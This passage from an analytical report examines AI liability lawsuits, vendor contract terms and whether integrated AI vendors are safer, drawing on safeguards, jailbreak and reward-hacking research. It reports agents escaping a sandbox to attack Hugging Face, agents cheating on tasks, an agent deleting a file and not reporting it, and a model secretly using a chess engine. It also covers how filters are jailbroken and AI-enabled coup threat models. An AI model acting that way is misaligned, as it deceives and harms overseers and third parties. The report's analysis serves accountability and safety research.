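The directive also doesn't cover damage a model causes before its developer has put it on the market or into service. Recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm during testing (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove negligence, but withdrew it in 2025. Members of the European Parliament were split in October over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

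### Lawsuits in the United States

American courts are applying older law to the same problem. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI chatbots, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued the company's founders and Google, claiming that Google had helped build the technology behind the chatbots. The founders had worked at Google before starting the company and later returned there.

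In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the claims go ahead. She accepted that Character.AI could be a product in claims about its design. She also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia had alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into Character.AI. Garcia still had to prove that Google was responsible. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury in those cases will decide how much responsibility a supplier of models, money or computing has for another company's chatbot.

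Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. OpenAI had trained the model, GPT-4o, and also ran ChatGPT, its memory and its safeguards, so the parents didn't have to work out which layer was at fault to know whom to sue. They claimed that the product was defective and that OpenAI had launched it without enough testing. They also said that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm.

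In November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms by using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and getting around its protections. The dispute supports both views of integration, because the parents had an obvious defendant, but the company could still blame the user and rely on terms it had written itself. A jury would have to decide whether a safeguard that a teenager can get around is adequate.

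Another suit seeks to hold a vendor's partner liable as well. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's delusions and that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o despite knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. If the claim against Microsoft succeeds, a company that invests in a vendor and takes part in its safety decisions could be liable for a product it didn't sell.

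Responsibility can also move from a customer to its supplier. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminated against him when he applied for jobs. Workday argued that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed part of their hiring to its software. In May 2025 she let Mobley pursue his age-discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants, but she hasn't found that Workday discriminated.

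California has removed one of Nissenbaum's barriers by statute. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't use the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm or that someone else was at fault, so a vendor and its customer can each blame the other.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can investigate without waiting for a victim to sue. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was now examining possible violations of consumer protection law and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and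 privacy policies.

Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. The agency is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which suits integrated products because the FTC can compare what a company promised about the whole system with what the system did, whichever layer failed. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could be costly and might force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law, and an investigation doesn't by itself compensate anyone.

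### What the contracts leave to the customer

Most disputes between a vendor and a business customer will depend on their contract. The main vendors' standard terms were similar in 2025, although large customers can negotiate their own.

| Terms | Most the vendor would pay | Protection against other people's claims |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers | The past 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is more | None |
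| Anthropic, consumers | The past six months' payments or $100, whichever is more | None |
| OpenAI, businesses | The past 12 months' payments | Intellectual property |
| Anthropic, businesses | The past 12 months' payments | Intellectual property |
| Google Cloud | The past 12 months' payments | Intellectual property, for both training data and output |
| DeepSeek's open weights | Nothing; the licence disclaims all liability | None |

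The law overrides some of the limits, and the limits also have exceptions. The protection in the last column is an indemnity, a promise to defend the customer and pay if someone else sues. Vendors offered it mainly because companies feared copyright suits over AI output. It doesn't help a hospital whose patient sues over a missed diagnosis.

The new EU directive stops a company from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, but it doesn't ban limits between companies. Suppose the maker of a medical product pays a vendor $50,000 a month for a model, and a defect in the model injures a patient who wins $2 million from the maker. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at 12 months of fees, the maker could recover at most $600,000 and would lose the other $1.4 million, even if only the vendor could have prevented the defect. The vendor might pay more if the patient sued it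 directly, since the cap wouldn't apply to the patient.

A bundle could increase the amount a customer can recover when a contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees. If a hospital paid $10,000 a month for speech-to-text and $40,000 a month to other suppliers, it could recover at most $120,000 from the speech-to-text company. A single contract for the whole system might raise that limit to $600,000. But some vendors calculate the limit separately for each service, so the customer has to check.

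Indemnities can also favour integrated products. In 2025, Anthropic's indemnity didn't cover claims that arose from customers' changes or from combining Claude with other companies' technology. A vendor can reasonably refuse to cover parts it doesn't control, but a company that assembles its own system may then have to bear a risk that the vendor would have covered if the company had bought everything from it.

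Customers could demand better terms if they had good alternatives. Hopkins and colleagues argue that because there are few leading model providers, they face little competitive pressure to offer balanced liability clauses. The providers' standard terms are similar, which fits that view. But contracts for ordinary business software have similar limits, and a vendor with millions of customers couldn't easily insure itself against all their possible losses.

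A dispute over ordinary software shows how much money can depend on a clause limiting liability. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers and grounded thousands of Delta Air Lines flights. Delta put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, which could allow damages above the limit, partly because Delta alleged that CrowdStrike hadn't tested the update on even one computer before releasing it.

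## Does integration make AI safer?

CrowdStrike's update did so much damage because one company could change millions of computers at once. An AI vendor that runs its own model has similar power, and can use it to make people safer by filtering requests, suspending abusive accounts, fixing a fault for every user on the same day and guarding the model's weights against theft. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of these powers. But a vendor can also misuse these powers, and the public evidence doesn't show that more integrated vendors' models behave better.

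### One model, two products

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with the same weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos 5.1 directly, with some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November.

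The difference between the two products therefore lies outside the weights, mostly in classifiers that check requests. Anthropic trains its cybersecurity classifiers to sort requests into four categories, from most clearly dangerous to most clearly benign. If a classifier flags a request to Fable, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that these "fallbacks" occurred in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

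A vendor might prefer to give a weaker answer to a flagged request rather than ban the user, because a classifier can flag far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one request in 100,000 is a real attempt to build a cyberweapon. The classifier catches 99 percent of these attempts and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of all other requests. Out of 10 million requests, it would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag about 50,000 harmless ones. If the vendor suspended users for every flagged request, it would be acting on about 500 harmless requests for each dangerous one.

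Anthropic also limits the model through product design. All Claude Enterprise customers can use Claude Security, a tool that runs on Mythos 5.1, scans their code for weaknesses and suggests fixes. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that these customers get the model's findings but can't write its prompts. In the Claude app, safety instructions in the system prompt made the model better at handling harmful requests. A company that builds a product on the API may have to write its own.

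### Changing the safeguards for everyone

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its launch, because of a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the model was back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocked this technique "in over 99% of cases". In August, a further update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in Anthropic's own tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic, 2026). Users didn't have to install anything to get either change.

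A filter works better when the vendor can also suspend accounts. If a filter stops 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. If the vendor closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5 percent. But the attacker can open more accounts. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data.

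That accusation also shows a limit to guarding a model's weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. If he is right, an open model gained some of a closed model's abilities without anyone stealing the weights.

### Protection inside the weights

People who download an open-weight model can run it offline, where its developer can't monitor or suspend them. They can also quickly remove its safeguards, as Forkast noted when Moonshot released Kimi K3. A developer that wants lasting protection has to build it into the weights.

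Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming, which Moonshot could hardly remove from a coding model.

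The method may work better for biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of small models. The models still lacked most of this knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text. But they could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and an agent with a search tool could find that information itself.

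Removing knowledge from the weights also affects people with good reasons to use it. Anthropic can give vetted security teams a less restricted version of its model while filtering everyone else's requests. Moonshot's approach makes Kimi less useful to both defenders and attackers, though skilled defenders could train the missing abilities back in.

A company that hosts Kimi can add its own classifiers. According to TechInformed, the licence for Kimi K3 requires some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, which could use such agreements to require filters. A criminal with a private copy would ignore any such requirement. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends that before organisations give an agent access to real systems, they decide who owns it, approves its access, monitors it and can stop it. A company that runs open weights has to do all of this itself.

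Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, says the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reports. AISI earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. On that estimate, a closed model's safeguards only delay the misuse of a given ability by months. The delay is still useful if defenders use it to fix their software.

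### The vendor polices its own product

An integrated vendor sets the sensitivity of its own filters. False alarms annoy paying customers immediately, while missed attacks mostly hurt other people, perhaps much later. Anthropic has loosened its filters several times since June. It says it did this by making them more accurate, which would help everyone, but outsiders can't easily check whether they also miss more attacks.

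Safety rules can also serve a commercial purpose. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, highlighted a passage in which Anthropic described measures in Fable 5 that "limit Claude's effectiveness" for people developing frontier models. Anthropic's reason was that recent models can speed up their own development. The measures also protected its business, since its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models. Customers would not have known when the measures applied. In a changelog dated two days after the launch, in the Fable 5 *System Card* (2026), Anthropic called this the "initial version" of the measures, so it seems to have revised them quickly once people objected.

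Outside assessors may reduce this conflict of interest, though Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's arrangement with them will amount to meaningful oversight. Other companies can also expose a vendor's failures. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. OpenAI's control over its own models didn't prevent the attack. Hugging Face was the first to disclose it, on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

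### Faults that reach everyone

A vendor's mistake can reach every user at once, as the flattering GPT-4o update did. On 10 June 2025, a routine operating-system update disconnected many of OpenAI's GPU servers from the network, and people had trouble using ChatGPT and the API for much of the day. A year later, Fable 5 was suspended for nearly three weeks for reasons unrelated to any technical fault, and customers who had built products around the model had to use something else.

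Buying from separate suppliers doesn't always spread the risk. On 18 November 2025, a faulty configuration file at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time because both competing products depended on Cloudflare. A vendor that ran its own network would have avoided that failure, but doing so may not be safer. When part of Amazon's cloud failed on 20 October 2025, Amazon's own assistant, Alexa, failed along with many outside companies' products.

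A customer can keep a second vendor as a backup, but the backup is less useful if both vendors rely on the same supplier. Suppose each vendor is unavailable 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a fifth of each vendor's downtime comes from a supplier they share, the customer will have no service for nearly nine hours a year.

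Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If they had guessed at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but the most accurate models also made similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Using several vendors therefore gives some protection against shared mistakes, but less than the number of vendors suggests.

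### Fewer people who can refuse

Some researchers worry more about deliberate abuse of power than about accidents. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Advanced AI could do their work instead. The danger is greatest if a few leaders have exclusive access to the best models, or if somebody secretly trains widely used models to be loyal to them.

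Integration could make AI less safe by removing outside companies that might notice dangerous projects or object to them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records of large AI projects, verify what their customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. Google runs Gemini in its own data centres, so no outside cloud company can do this. Anthropic's suppliers could in principle refuse to run a dangerous project, but a vendor that replaced such suppliers with its own chips and data centres would remove that check.

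So far this check is mostly theoretical. Cloud companies usually promise not to look at their customers' data, and a supplier expecting more than $100 billion from Anthropic has a strong reason not to cut it off. The clearest example of a supplier's refusal is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which Anthropic was the supplier rather than the customer. Its refusal made the disagreement public but didn't prevent the uses it objected to, because the Pentagon could look for another vendor. If the Pentagon had built its own model, no outside vendor could have refused.

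When AI is concentrated in six large vendors, a government can inspect or restrict it much more easily than when thousands of companies run downloaded weights, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. This helps if the government uses the power well, but it also makes AI easier for a government to misuse.

### Testing what customers actually use

Testing the model alone can make a product look more or less dangerous than it is. Without its filters, the model behind Fable 5.1 would answer some hacking requests that Fable blocks. But Anthropic, as quoted by paddo, found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks "measures slightly less aligned" than Mythos 5.1 alone. This was because the older models Fable falls back to answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

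For the first time, Anthropic also ran its tests of attacks on agents with the product's normal safeguards switched on. In one test, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, handled 64 percent of the requests and accounted for every successful attack. None of Fable's own 2,826 answers led to one. In a test of computer use, 21 of the 29 successful attacks ran on a fallback model. An attacker will therefore often face Opus 4.8, so a test of Fable's weights alone would miss the product's weakest part. The figures don't show that the fallback made each request more dangerous, because the classifiers chose which requests it received and probably sent it the worst ones.

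The safeguards also make the product less capable. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of scientific and engineering tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8. Anthropic attributes the difference to its earlier, less precise cybersecurity filters, although none of the tasks was about cybersecurity.

A single setting can greatly change how well a model resists attacks. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Turning on reasoning cut the attacks' success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast by about 45 percentage points. People using an app built on Grok may have no way to know which setting the app's developer chose.

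Testing one agent at a time can also mislead. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. A company that controls the harness could try to hide rejected work from other agents, but it would have to test the agents as a team to discover that this was necessary.

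Evaluators have started to say more clearly what they are testing. OpenAI divides the claims an evaluation can support into what a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how models compare under equivalent conditions. It also expects evaluators to check whether refusals hid an ability. Anthropic scored Fable 5.1 at zero on some computer-use and office tasks where its filters intervened. These scores fairly measure the product, but they don't show what the model could do for someone who got past the filters.

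### Does integration predict behaviour?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests on many vendors' models. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The table combines results from the tracker with others that Faisal reported.

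| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
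| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google is the most integrated of these vendors, but one of its models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated nearly eight times as often as another, Gemini 4 Neon. The number of layers Google owns can't explain a difference between two of its own models. Anthropic's cheating rate fell from 14.1 percent with Opus 5 to 4.1 percent with Opus 5.5 while the company was still renting its computing power.

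Comparing vendors doesn't isolate the effect of integration either. OpenAI and Anthropic own fewer layers than Google and had the lowest rates, but their models also differ from Google's in size, age and training. The Decoder reports that AISI concluded from its own tests that training techniques "substantially" shape how much a model cheats. There are too few vendors to separate these causes statistically. The benchmark also measures how agents behave on ordinary tasks, so its results don't reflect whether a vendor catches criminals or suspends their accounts.

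The rankings change with the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated less often than three OpenAI models in AISI's earlier cybersecurity tests, in 9.1 percent of runs compared with 11.4 to 14.1 percent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some. Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test, which hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

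Small changes in wording can matter even more. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to play chess as a test of its own ability, and the model secretly used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition of "own ability" that told the model to rely on its own thinking, it used the program in none of five games, though that is a small sample. A benchmark may therefore partly measure how models interpret unclear rules.

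Gray Swan's figures are also uncertain. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its rank among nearby models could easily change. The gap between Google's two models, however, is far too wide to be chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A fairer test of integration would keep the weights the same and change who supplies the other layers. Researchers could run identical scenarios on Claude through Anthropic's own service and through Amazon's cloud, or on Kimi through Moonshot and through several outside hosts, using the same harness each time. Any consistent difference would come from the serving and safeguards rather than the model. Repeating the test with different harnesses would measure that layer separately. These tests still wouldn't show whether owning more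 layers changes how carefully a company trains its models.
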